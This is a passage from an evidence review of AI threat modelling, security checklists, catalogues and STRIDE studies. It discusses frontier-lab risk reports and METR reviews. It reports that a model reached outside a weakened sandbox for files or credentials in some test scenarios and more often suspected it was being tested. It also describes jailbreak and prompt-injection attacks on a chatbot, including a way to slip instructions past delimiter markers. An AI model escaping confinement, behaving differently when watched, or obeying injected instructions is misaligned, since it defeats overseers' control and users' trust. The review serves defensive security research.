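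The two products also make it easier to adjust the safeguards. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with larger reductions in cybersecurity than in biology. Anthropic says the protection is just as robust. The reduction could come from a better classifier that lets through more harmless requests without missing more harmful ones, or from a looser classifier that misses more of both. Distinguishing between these explanations requires knowing the share of harmful requests that got through.

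### How a company decides that it has crossed a threshold

Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not for novel weapons. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which expert teams worked with the model on difficult biological problems. According to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but they estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

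Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. This is a good objection, and the support company avoided it by setting its pass mark before the test. Without a fixed mark, a company whose models each improve only slightly on the last could decide every time that the improvement didn't matter.

The automated-research threshold is numerical, but it also proved hard to apply. One way to cross it is for AI to double the rate of progress. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing power together give a ninefold improvement in a normal year. Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, for an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

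Anthropic concluded that its use of Mythos 5.2 had not doubled the rate of progress. It estimated that progress was 1.88 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When its researchers refitted the estimate 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. Mowshowitz argues that nobody could be confident in Anthropic's conclusion when 2 is well inside the interval, and he is right about the statistics.

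The day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold after all. The policy applies when the company either observes or expects the faster progress, and Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models. Under Anthropic's own table, developers at this threshold should have security roughly at SL4 and protection against their own executives, but crossing it did not by itself oblige Anthropic to have either.

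### METR's review of the risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe. The section on misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers didn't intend) rests on eight main claims. The first is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills needed to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Others concern how likely hidden misalignment is and whether Anthropic's safeguards would limit the harm.

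METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. It based this view mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk.

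The reason for the agreement matters for later models. If a model is safe because it can't do much covertly, a stronger successor needs a new argument, whereas effective safeguards might carry over. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 already found stronger covert capabilities, though not enough, in the company's view, to overturn its conclusion. A mapping for this risk should therefore record "limited capability" as an assumption with an expiry date. Listing it as a control would make the risk look covered even after the limit had gone, until someone noticed the change.

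In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to update the public version of the report in response. Outside reviewers can therefore improve a company's risk argument even when they cannot stop a release.

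Anthropic's clearest public reply to METR about the limits of outside checking concerns a different document, a November report on how quickly AI is speeding up the company's research. Co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish accepts that heavy redactions make the work harder for others to check, but defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster.

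### What outsiders cannot check

Weight security is among the hardest parts to verify because a detailed account of the defences would help a thief. In the misalignment part of Anthropic's August report, the subsection on model weight security takes up less than a page. Readers can learn which attackers a company wants to stop, but they usually have to take its word that the defences would work.

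A reviewer with private access can sometimes narrow this gap. Material missing from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is worrying because a public reader would have been too confident in the monitoring. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR says that except where noted, it saw no redacted information that was important to its conclusions. By contrast, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's warning about the November report on research speed, which was that some of the key findings behind its conclusions were redacted.

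Anthropic's policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions prevent outsiders from judging the risk. Company officials, the board or the trust that helps govern Anthropic can decide that the redactions meet that test, so the company has a say in when a review is compulsory. The trust can also request a review in other cases. The policy usefully bars reviewers from having a financial interest in Anthropic and lets them publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

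The company may also be unaware of a gap. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report, describes a fault in the classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. After finding it, Anthropic revised its past assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An auditor who checked only whether the mapping included a classifier would have missed the fault.

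Even good test results leave some doubt about the newest models. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine the model. Most could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But compared with other recent Claude models, Mythos 5.2 more often expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic concedes that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

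## Experiments comparing structured and ad hoc security reviews

Maintaining a mapping takes time, so a company will want to know whether reviewing a system with one reveals more problems than having a capable person review it in their own way. Researchers have run controlled experiments on parts of this question, but they studied ordinary software and air traffic management rather than AI systems.

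The findings about how people use lists probably apply to AI reviews too. A reviewer can get lost in a 2,500-page catalogue whether or not the system contains a language model. The size of any benefit may differ, because most developers know something about storing passwords and far fewer have dealt with data poisoning. A catalogue could help AI reviewers more, by telling them about attacks they have never seen, or less, if they don't understand the entries well enough to apply them.

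### Precision, recall and missed threats

Experimenters often compare a reviewer's list of threats with an answer key that specialists have prepared. A correct entry is a true positive (TP) and an incorrect one is a false positive (FP). A real threat that the reviewer missed is a false negative (FN). Two measures follow from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

Suppose reviewers at the support company list eight threats, two of which could not happen in their system, and the answer key has ten. Their precision is 6/8, or 75%, and their recall is 6/10, or 60%. Recall matters more for a mapping, because even full coverage of the listed threats would leave the company without controls for the four that the reviewers missed.

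Outside an experiment, reviewers have no list of correct answers to check their findings against. Mbaka and Tuma (2024) point out that threat analysis has no guarantee of completeness and no agreed end point, so practitioners spend time going back over their material. Their paper, *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, describes a plan to test whether diagrams or a language model's advice help people tell real threats from bogus ones.

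### Catalogues in air traffic management

A 2023 study in *Empirical Software Engineering* tested whether catalogues improve a risk assessment. Participants assessed a remotely operated control tower, in which air traffic controllers watch an airport through cameras and sensors from a distant centre. They received a list of the assets and had two days to identify threats and choose controls.

One group used a specialised catalogue for air traffic management, with 32 threats in 155 pages and links from each threat to its controls. A second group used a general German catalogue of about 2,500 pages, with 621 threats and 1,444 controls, and the links between them in a separate section. A third group had no catalogue. Independent industry specialists then graded each resulting set of threats and controls from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent), mainly on how specific and relevant they were.

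Security experts with a catalogue got better grades than those without one, both for threats (p = 0.02) and for controls (p = 0.03). (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the catalogue had no effect.) This is the most encouraging experimental result for catalogues, but it comes from a very small sample of 15 professionals, or 16 according to one sentence in the paper. Their groups work out as follows.

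| Security knowledge | Catalogue | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 5 |
| Yes | Specialised or general | 4 |
| No | Specialised or general | 6 |

The main result therefore compares four people with five. The term "expert" also overstates their experience. They reported knowing about security or privacy, but only three of all the professionals reported any experience of security risk assessment, and none had more than two years. The paper's limitations section describes 18 participants as experts with 5 to 15 years of such experience, which doesn't match the paper's own figures, where 18 is the number of students.

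The researchers used the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks all participants by score and calculates how likely chance alone would be to separate the groups at least as well as observed. The four people with a catalogue could occupy 126 different combinations of the nine ranks. If all four outscored the five without one, the two-sided p-value would be 2/126, or about 0.016, the lowest possible for groups of this size. The reported p-values therefore imply that the groups hardly overlapped. But if just one of the four had scored below three of the five, the p-value would have risen to 14/126, or about 0.11, so one unusually weak or strong participant could determine whether the result was significant. The paper also reports random assignment only for the students, so the professionals with a catalogue may have been better to begin with.

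The 18 students worked in nine pairs, five using the specialised catalogue and four using the general one. The quality of their work did not differ significantly between the two groups, although the students considered the specialised catalogue more useful. The researchers also tested for equivalence, but the grades did not show, at the usual 5% level, that any difference was smaller than the chosen margin of 0.7 points on the five-point scale. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the catalogues work equally well, and with only nine pairs it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

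A company short of security staff would most want to know whether a catalogue can replace expertise. In *The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015), non-experts using catalogues identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts working without catalogues. The 2023 study builds on that work but describes the comparison as inconclusive, because it could establish neither a difference nor equivalence. The later reading is safer, so the support company shouldn't assume that a developer with a copy of ATLAS can replace a security specialist.

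Participants' remarks suggest why the form of a catalogue matters. One user of the specialised catalogue said that once they had a threat, "finding the controls was really a mechanical task". A user of the general catalogue found it harder to choose controls because that catalogue did not link threats directly to them. Another participant, who had no catalogue, watched neighbours get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to the same two or three items.

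These remarks support using catalogues that link risks directly to controls, such as the CoSAI Risk Map. But the students' controls were not measurably better when they used the linked catalogue. Anyone who copies controls mechanically can also miss advice that has no control code, such as the advice in SAFE-AI's row on model poisoning.

The researchers also interviewed 20 air traffic management specialists, who averaged seven years of experience in risk assessment. Some preferred to brainstorm first and then check the catalogue for anything they had missed. Novices were more likely to use a catalogue as the source of their answers. This difference matters when a company decides who should fill in its mapping, because a novice may not notice what the catalogue lacks.

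Everyone in the experiment followed the same structured method, with or without a catalogue. The results therefore concern the value of adding a catalogue to a structured review. They don't show how a group would have done with an ad hoc review of the tower.

### Asking developers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, came closer to testing an ad hoc review. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java code for registering users on a website. The code had two planted flaws: it wrote a user's e-mail address and unencrypted password to an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old algorithm that attackers can break.

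The researchers randomly assigned each developer to one of four groups. Two groups received a checklist as well as a request to focus on security. The general checklist had 22 items, cut from OWASP's 78, and the tailored one had seven, all relevant to the code. Both checklists included items that pointed to the planted flaws.

| Instructions | Developers | Found the logging flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
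|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Focus on security | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Focus on security, with the general checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Focus on security, with the tailored checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

(The paper prints 61% in the last cell, but 28 out of 41 is 68%.)

Developers who were only asked to focus on security were about 4.4 times as likely to detect a flaw as those given no security instructions (54% versus 12%). The abstract reports that detection became eight times as probable, but that figure is a ratio of odds, meaning successes divided by failures. Each developer had two flaws to find. The 33 without security instructions succeeded in 8 of 66 chances, for odds of 8/58, or 0.14. The 41 asked to focus on security succeeded in 44 of 82, for odds of 44/38, or 1.16, which is about eight times as high. Detection rose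 about 15-fold for the logging flaw, which only one developer without security instructions found, and less than threefold for MD5.

Even a 4.4-fold increase is large for one sentence of instruction. Braz and colleagues cite similar results from research on writing code. No student in that research stored passwords securely without being asked to, while twelve of those who were asked achieved some level of security. Several developers in the code review experiment said they had focused on other things, such as the structure of the code.

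Neither checklist added a significant improvement. The developers who focused on security without a checklist were in effect doing an ad hoc review, so comparing them with the developers who used one is the most direct comparison in these experiments between ad hoc and checklist-based security reviews.

The result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. The tailored checklist group found the MD5 flaw 7 percentage points more often than the group without a checklist, but a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points less often to 28 points more often. The experiment counted only whether developers found the two planted flaws, so it can't show whether the checklists reduced false alarms. Of the 522 people who opened the online experiment, only 150 provided usable results. They may have been more careful than the average developer, even without a checklist.

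The developers' explanations suggest that a checklist can direct reviewers to the right line of code without giving them the knowledge to assess it. Some who missed the MD5 flaw despite having a checklist didn't know that the algorithm was weak, and one had thought it was a good choice. In the support company, an engineer who thinks that poisoning means corrupted files could honestly tick "training data checked for poisoning" after opening every ticket without an error.

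A checklist may also be more useful while developers are writing code. Braz and colleagues mention research on vulnerability reports, in which outsiders were 2.92 times as likely to find a new vulnerability when developers hadn't followed OWASP's checklist at that stage. That research wasn't a controlled experiment, and teams that complete checklists may be more careful in other ways.

In interviews published by the Dutch national cybersecurity centre, NCSC (2025), organisations valued threat modelling for uncovering threats, but perhaps even more for making developers aware of security. Many interviewees preferred pragmatic techniques to rigorous processes and thought the development team's motivation mattered more than a rule requiring threat modelling. If awareness provides most of the benefit, a short workshop might achieve much of what a long procedure does.

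### How many threats STRIDE teams miss

STRIDE is the structured method with the most experimental evidence here. In *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen studied 57 final-year master's students. In the main part of the study, 41 of them worked in ten teams to draw a data-flow diagram of a digital publishing system for newspapers and analyse it using STRIDE's catalogue of threats.

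On average, a team found 21.1 correct threats, listed 4.9 incorrect ones and missed 38.7. Averaged over the teams, precision (the share of listed threats that were correct) was about 81%, and recall (the share of threats they should have found that they did find) was about 36%.

The teams' results varied widely, even though all the teams had the same training and the same catalogue. One found 53 of 55 applicable threats, another found 8 of 60, and half the teams had a recall of 25% or less. A company therefore can't infer much about how complete a threat model is from knowing which method was used. The hours a team spent were also unrelated to the number of correct threats it found.

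The 36% may overstate the share of threats that participants found. Scandariato and colleagues built the answer key from STRIDE's own catalogue, so a threat absent from the catalogue could not count as missed. However, the participants were students, and experienced analysts might do better. The study had no group working without STRIDE, so it doesn't show whether an ad hoc review would have missed more or fewer than two-thirds of the threats.

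Two later experiments compared versions of STRIDE. In one version, analysts examine each element of the diagram separately, and in the other, they examine each interaction between elements. In *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2022), 45 students analysed a home monitoring system, mostly in pairs. Precision was 0.40 for the first version and 0.43 for the second. The difference wasn't significant, but the experiment didn't show that the versions were equivalent either.

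Those figures are about half the precision that Scandariato and colleagues measured, but Mbaka and Tuma marked differently, counting a threat as incorrect if the students left out its description, even when they had chosen the right element and class. One pair listed 63 incorrect threats and 7 correct ones. The original experiment, which had larger teams, found precision of 0.62 and 0.58.

The replication didn't measure missed threats, and two papers co-written by Katja Tuma conflict on what the original study found about them. Mbaka and Tuma report a significant difference in recall between the two versions, but *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, 2019) reports none.

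The 2019 paper is a case study with seven practitioners in the car industry. Two teams analysed a mobile app that updates the software in vehicles. A team of three used ordinary STRIDE, in which analysts list threats and then rank them. A team of four used a version in which analysts first identify the most important assets, so that they can concentrate on serious risks from the start.

| | Ordinary STRIDE | Assets first |
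|---|---|---|
| Threats documented | 27 | 13 |
| Too little detail to judge | 15 | 0 |
| Correct threats | 12 | 13 |
| Correct high-priority threats | 4 | 8 |

The team using ordinary STRIDE produced a list twice as long as the other team's, but many of its entries were too vague to assess, such as "The phone can be hacked" and one that mentioned only that the team could lose the credentials. The other team described how an attacker could collect the data. It also found all four high-priority threats on the first team's list, and four more.

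Only six correct threats appeared on both lists, so each team missed several that the other found. For an important system, a second team may be more useful than a longer list from the first. But this case involved only one pair of teams, and Tuma and colleagues acknowledge that how well the members worked together may explain part of the difference. Some of the researchers had also invented the version that did better. Both teams used a structured method, so this case can't show how either would compare with an ad hoc review.

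### Threat modelling in New York City

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues studied what happened when New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computer systems, adopted threat modelling. Before the study, it relied mainly on suppliers' security products and compliance with city and industry guidelines. When the researchers asked how staff assessed the city's security, 13 of 25 participants weren't sure which programmes or policies applied.

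In 2017, the researchers taught those 25 people a method called Center of Gravity, which began as a military strategy. Analysts start from the organisation's objective and identify the one asset that everything else depends on. They then work out what that asset needs, what could take those things away, and how to prevent that. Each participant had an hour of training and later spent an hour applying the method to their own job.

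Participants proposed 147 measures. They classed 33% as new, 31% as improvements to existing defences, and 36% as already sufficiently in place. The 64% described as new in the paper's introduction includes the improvements. Two senior leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they identified, but that only 16 had enough detail to carry out immediately.

The city then carried out some of the plans. Within 120 days, the new defences had blocked 541 intrusion attempts and prevented attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts. Staff had also fixed three previously unknown flaws in public web servers. These outcomes are more persuasive than a grade or a longer list because they involve real attacks. The city had placed the defences where it previously had blind spots, so it is fairly clear that they produced these results.

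It is less clear how much the method itself contributed. Stevens and colleagues had no control group because they were working inside an operating security team. The same 25 people might have proposed equally good measures if someone had given them two hours, a whiteboard and a promise that management would listen. Participation was also voluntary, so the study may have attracted the employees who were most interested in the idea. The results are good evidence that setting aside time to think about threats can help, at least in an organisation that had relied on compliance, but weaker evidence for choosing this method over another.

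### Why the results differ

A catalogue helped the air traffic professionals, while a checklist didn't help the code reviewers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies used different tasks and measures.

| Study | Task | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 catalogue study | Find threats and controls for a remote tower | Other catalogue or none, always with the same method | Specialists' grades |
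| Braz and colleagues | Review 160 lines of code | Security review without a list; review without security instructions | Detection of two planted flaws |
| Scandariato and colleagues | Apply STRIDE to a publishing system | None | Precision, recall and speed |
| Mbaka and Tuma | Apply STRIDE to a home monitoring system | Another version of STRIDE | Precision and speed |
| Tuma and colleagues | Apply STRIDE to a vehicle update app | Another version of STRIDE | Correct threats and their priority |
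| Stevens and colleagues | Plan defences for one's own job | The same staff before training | Plans, confidence and blocked attacks |

Differences between the tasks may explain much of the disagreement. A code reviewer has to notice a flaw that is already on the screen, so a reminder to think about security may be enough. An analyst who has only a description of a control tower must imagine what could go wrong, and a catalogue can suggest problems they would never have thought of. Building a mapping mostly involves this kind of imagining, particularly at the design stage. The support company's team, for example, failed to imagine that a false promise in a reply could lead to a court case against the company.

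The outcome measures may also matter. Reviewers either find a planted flaw or miss it, whereas a specialist grading a list of threats has to judge how relevant and specific the list is. A catalogue's standard terms and complete-looking entries might raise the grade even if the list identifies no additional dangers. The 2023 study can't separate these effects, and its three graders agreed only moderately.

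A fairer test would give two groups the same system, time and request to look for security risks, but give only one group a structured method and a catalogue. Specialists who didn't know which group had produced which list would then count the missed threats, using an answer key drawn from several sources, such as past incidents and actual attacks on the system. If the key came only from the catalogue, the group with the catalogue would have an advantage. None of these six studies did all of this, and the one that came closest used a page or two of code.

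## Evidence from reviews of AI systems

Researchers have also tried threat modelling and hazard analysis on AI systems, mostly in case studies without a comparison group. These studies give some idea of what the methods find and miss, but are less useful for judging whether an ad hoc review would have done worse.

### Three methods on one company's software

The closest match to the support assistant is a system at a small or medium-sized company that reads customers' e-mails and PDF attachments and writes market reports for them. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, applied three threat-modelling methods to it. They had searched the literature in June 2025, when only 8 of 337 papers met their criteria, and chose these three from the eight:

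- **AIaaS** divides a system into data, model, environment and process, and lists STRIDE threats for each.
- **ADMIn** starts from attacks on datasets, models and inputs.
- **ThreatFinderAI** is the tool by von der Assen and colleagues that looks up threats from a labelled diagram.

The researchers focused on the four processes that involve AI. They then checked which categories in OWASP's list for LLM applications each method had identified. One of the ten categories, on weaknesses in vector databases, didn't apply to this system.

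| OWASP category | AIaaS | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption (running up computing costs) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
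| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
| Misinformation | No | No | No |
| **Total** | **3 of 9** | **4 of 9** | **4 of 9** |

All three methods together cover only 4 of the 9 categories, no more than ADMIn or ThreatFinderAI alone, because all three miss the other five. By this measure, a second method would have helped only a company that started with AIaaS, which missed prompt injection in a system that reads e-mail from strangers.

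The two main weak spots that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues identify are the supply chain and threats that involve people, such as staff trusting a model's output too readily. Both matter to the support company. A tampered model (R2) comes through the supply chain, and an unauthorised refund (R6) is a case of excessive agency.

The coverage figures may be too low because the researchers left out any unclear match between a threat and a category. ThreatFinderAI may also have an advantage because the categories come from OWASP and it takes some of its threats from another OWASP project. A "yes" means only that a method raised a threat of that kind. Nobody attacked the company's system to find out which threats were real.

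Seven members of the company's development team then read a report of the results and rated each method on a six-point scale. ThreatFinderAI came first on all seven questions, including whether the method "surfaced threats we would likely have missed otherwise". AIaaS scored higher than ADMIn on that question, even though it had missed prompt injection, which ADMIn found. The researchers attribute this to AIaaS's more detailed threat descriptions and to the fact that part of ADMIn concerns a company's own models, which this company doesn't have. All three methods got their lowest ratings for threats that involve people.

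The developers named prompt injection, data poisoning and data disclosure as the most valuable findings, and one called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". These responses are encouraging but weak evidence that a structured method is better than an ad hoc review, because no group did an unstructured review. The developers had already read the report when they had to guess what they would have missed without it. If they had spent an hour listing threats themselves before reading the report, the study would have had a baseline.

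An ad hoc threat model can also be useful. Jedrzejewski and colleagues cite security researchers who used one to plan successful attacks on an application built on ChatGPT models. That case has no comparison group either, so it doesn't show what a structured model would have added.

### A chatbot before and after fixes

The *STRIDE-AI* paper, from May 2026, also includes attacks. Its case study is a sandboxed chatbot that answers questions about an invented company's products and takes in customers' e-mails. The chatbot runs on Llama-3-8b, a small model that is weak by current standards. The researchers wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten in each of five categories, and ran each three times. Two reviewers judged whether the chatbot had left its permitted topics, revealed its instructions or produced forbidden content.

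The researchers then stripped formatting code from retrieved documents and put markers around each e-mail so that the model could distinguish it from the company's instructions.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Payload splitting (instructions in several harmless-looking pieces) | 90% | 20% |
| Context manipulation | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play | 85% | 20% |
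| Indirect injection through documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

Some of these figures can't be exact. Ten prompts run three times give 30 trials per category, and no whole number of successes out of 30 gives 85%, 75% or 15%. The overall 15% would likewise need 22.5 successes out of 150. Rounding to the nearest 5% would explain all of these figures, but it could not produce a fall from 80% to 15%, so the improvement is probably real.

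The result may not hold against a determined attacker. The paper describes no new attacks for the second round, and an attacker who learned about the markers could try typing a closing marker in the e-mail and putting instructions after it. Three runs of the same prompt also tend to have similar results, so the sample is closer to 50 independent trials than 150.

The case mostly tests the two fixes and provides little evidence about the mapping that led to them. Every category of attack succeeded at least 70% of the time, so the tests would have confirmed almost any prediction. They are therefore weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that its threat model correctly predicted indirect prompt injection as a critical risk. Most testers who saw a chatbot reading customers' e-mails would have tried prompt injection anyway. To test the mapping, the researchers would have had to compare these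 fixes with ones a second team chose without STRIDE-AI, using the same attacks on both versions of the chatbot.

### Audits of the standards themselves

Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities*, audited three published standards for gaps: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the British data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. Five researchers read them line by line, looking for any recommendation that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. They recorded 136 concerns, and four industry experts reviewed some of them.

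The abstract reports that the NIST framework leaves 69.23% of identified risks unaddressed. A reader could easily take this to mean that the framework misses 69% of known AI vulnerabilities. In fact, the paper defines the "compliance-security gap" as:

gap = concerns rated high or extremely high / all concerns

Both numbers come from the auditors' own list of concerns about the document. The measure also falls when the auditors find more trivial faults. The British toolkit's gap of 80% corresponds to 24 serious concerns out of 30. If the auditors had found another 20 trivial faults, the gap would have dropped to 48% (24 out of 50), and the toolkit would have looked much better.

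The paper's figures also conflict with each other. For NIST, the abstract gives 69.23%, or 54 of 78 concerns, but a later section gives 56.41%, or 44. The counts in the detailed results add up to 49, or 63%. By those counts, the British toolkit also has 63% and ALTAI has 61%, so the three percentages are nearly the same.

The individual concerns in *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* are more useful than the percentages. For example, NIST's guidance refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them and to "regular tracking" without specifying a frequency. If a company copied either phrase into its mapping, nobody could show that it had failed the control. The experts also corrected the auditors in places. The auditors had considered the toolkit's advice to consult a data protection officer too vague to enforce, until the experts pointed out that a company can document the consultation.

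According to the paper, two of the three documents were written to protect people's rights or promote trustworthy AI, and its criticism concerns organisations that use them as security guides. The study didn't measure what the auditors overlooked, so it is an audit of the documents' wording. A comparison with known vulnerabilities needs a separate list of threats.

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. OWASP's material on agents scored highest overall, with 65.3% coverage, and also scored highest for the design stage. A toolkit from the US Department of Defense's AI office scored highest for development and operation. The frameworks were weakest on unpredictable agent behaviour and data leakage.

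The 65.3% probably overstates OWASP's coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any category, which would be impossible if OWASP covered 65.3% of the threats. The percentage is most likely an average score divided by the maximum score. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average of 1.96 is 65.3% of the maximum, but a framework that covered nothing would still get 33%. OWASP's 1.96 is about 48% of the way from 1 to 3.

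The choice of threats, by contrast, probably lowered the scores. A generative AI model proposed about 1,700 candidates, and the researchers told it to explain how each one differed from risks that NIST and others had already documented for single AI systems. This made the list more original but removed many threats that existing frameworks cover well. A framework with a low score therefore lacks advice on these newer threats but may still cover ordinary prompt injection well.

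Some of the threats are still worth copying into a mapping. In one, a system automatically approves requests that nobody answers in time, so an attacker can submit a request on Friday evening and have it approved before Monday. The support company's testers checked that its refund tool pays nothing without approval, but a tool with such a timeout might pass that test during office hours.

*AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (2026) compares the causes of failures in public bodies with five governance standards, including ISO 27001 and NIST's AI framework. Supply chain exposure is among the causes these standards cover best. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues found almost the reverse for threat-modelling methods, so a company that uses both a standard and a threat model may fill a gap that either would leave on its own.

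None of the five standards addresses "shadow AI", which means staff using AI tools without the organisation's approval. A mapping of the support assistant wouldn't include it either. If an employee pasted customers' e-mails into a public chatbot, the leak would happen outside every system on the company's diagram.

### A method from safety engineering

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding out how complex systems become dangerous, and engineers have used it widely in aviation and other high-hazard industries. It suits problems in which every part works as designed and the combination still causes harm. The analysis has four steps:

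1. List the losses that people want to avoid, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. Draw who or what controls each process, and what feedback they get.
3. Ask how each control action could be unsafe.
4. Work out what could cause each unsafe action.

"Control" here means any command that one part of a system gives to another, which is broader than its meaning in the rest of a mapping. The third step uses four standard questions. For the employee's approval of a refund, the answers might look like this.

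| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What if nobody gives the approval? | A customer with a genuine claim never gets the money |
| What if someone gives it wrongly? | The company pays a fraudster |
| What if it comes at the wrong time? | The employee approves before the order record has loaded |
| What if it lasts too long? | The approval stays valid after the assistant changes the amount |

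A list of attacks would lead an analyst to the second answer and perhaps the fourth. The first and third need no attacker.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier companies' safety frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic method for identifying hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety argument for an AI agent and identified technical, human and organisational causes of failure that the outline had not stated explicitly.

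Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods may miss. This is plausible, but the evidence is one person's analysis of a document that wasn't meant to be exhaustive. A second careful reader might also have added to the document without using any method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might produce similar results. He recommends that companies run a small trial, compare its findings with those of their current process, and record the cost.

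The work STPA requires could be an obstacle, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes the method as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. In response, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects whose correction would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. However, the pilot concerned the reliability of Google's services, and the estimate is based on incidents that had already happened. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA's guidelines to machine learning, which should save companies some of the work of interpreting them.

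AI models could do more of the analysis, but they introduce their own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a language model to analyse hazards. The problems it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report e-mailed with unresolved errors. If the support company uses an AI tool to write its threat model, it should include that tool in its diagram.

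### What organisations report doing

The broadest recent survey is the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026). Its 804 respondents came from 92 countries and included executives, academics and public-sector security leaders, according to AB magazine's *companies strengthen cyber defences*. The share of organisations with a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment rose from 37% in 2025 to 64% in 2026. In 2026, 40% reported periodic reviews, 24% a single assessment, and about a third no process.

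TechRadar's *Businesses are finally taking action to crack down on AI security risks* notes that the Forum published the survey with Accenture. The Forum doesn't sell security products, but Accenture is a consultancy that sells security services. The survey is therefore more independent than a vendor's, but not fully independent.

Surveys by companies in the security business deserve more caution.

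| Survey | Who ran it | Finding | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* | World Economic Forum, with a consultancy | 64% assess AI tools before deployment | Doesn't show how thorough the assessments are |
| *AI Threat Landscape Report 2025* | HiddenLayer, which sells AI security products | 61% of organisations that deploy AI have no dedicated security strategy for it | HiddenLayer gains if readers feel unprepared |
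| 2026 SANS AI Survey | SANS Institute, which sells security training | Use of AI in security work rose from 50% to 78% in a year, and governance lagged behind | Concerns AI as a security tool, and not reviews of AI systems |

The HiddenLayer figure comes from the *STRIDE-AI* paper, which uses it to argue that a new framework is needed. FM magazine's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports the SANS results. The 64% and 61% figures don't necessarily conflict, because an organisation can check each new tool without having a strategy.

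None of these figures measures how many organisations keep a risk-to-control mapping. An "assessment" could be two days of red-team attacks or a form the supplier fills in, and both would count towards the 64%.

### The missing experiment

None of the studies above compares a mapping with a reviewer's own judgement on the same AI system. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues say that empirical evaluations of AI-aware threat modelling are limited, especially in real industrial settings. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a survey of research on attacks against AI agents, also calls for systematic evaluation to complement the lists of threats.

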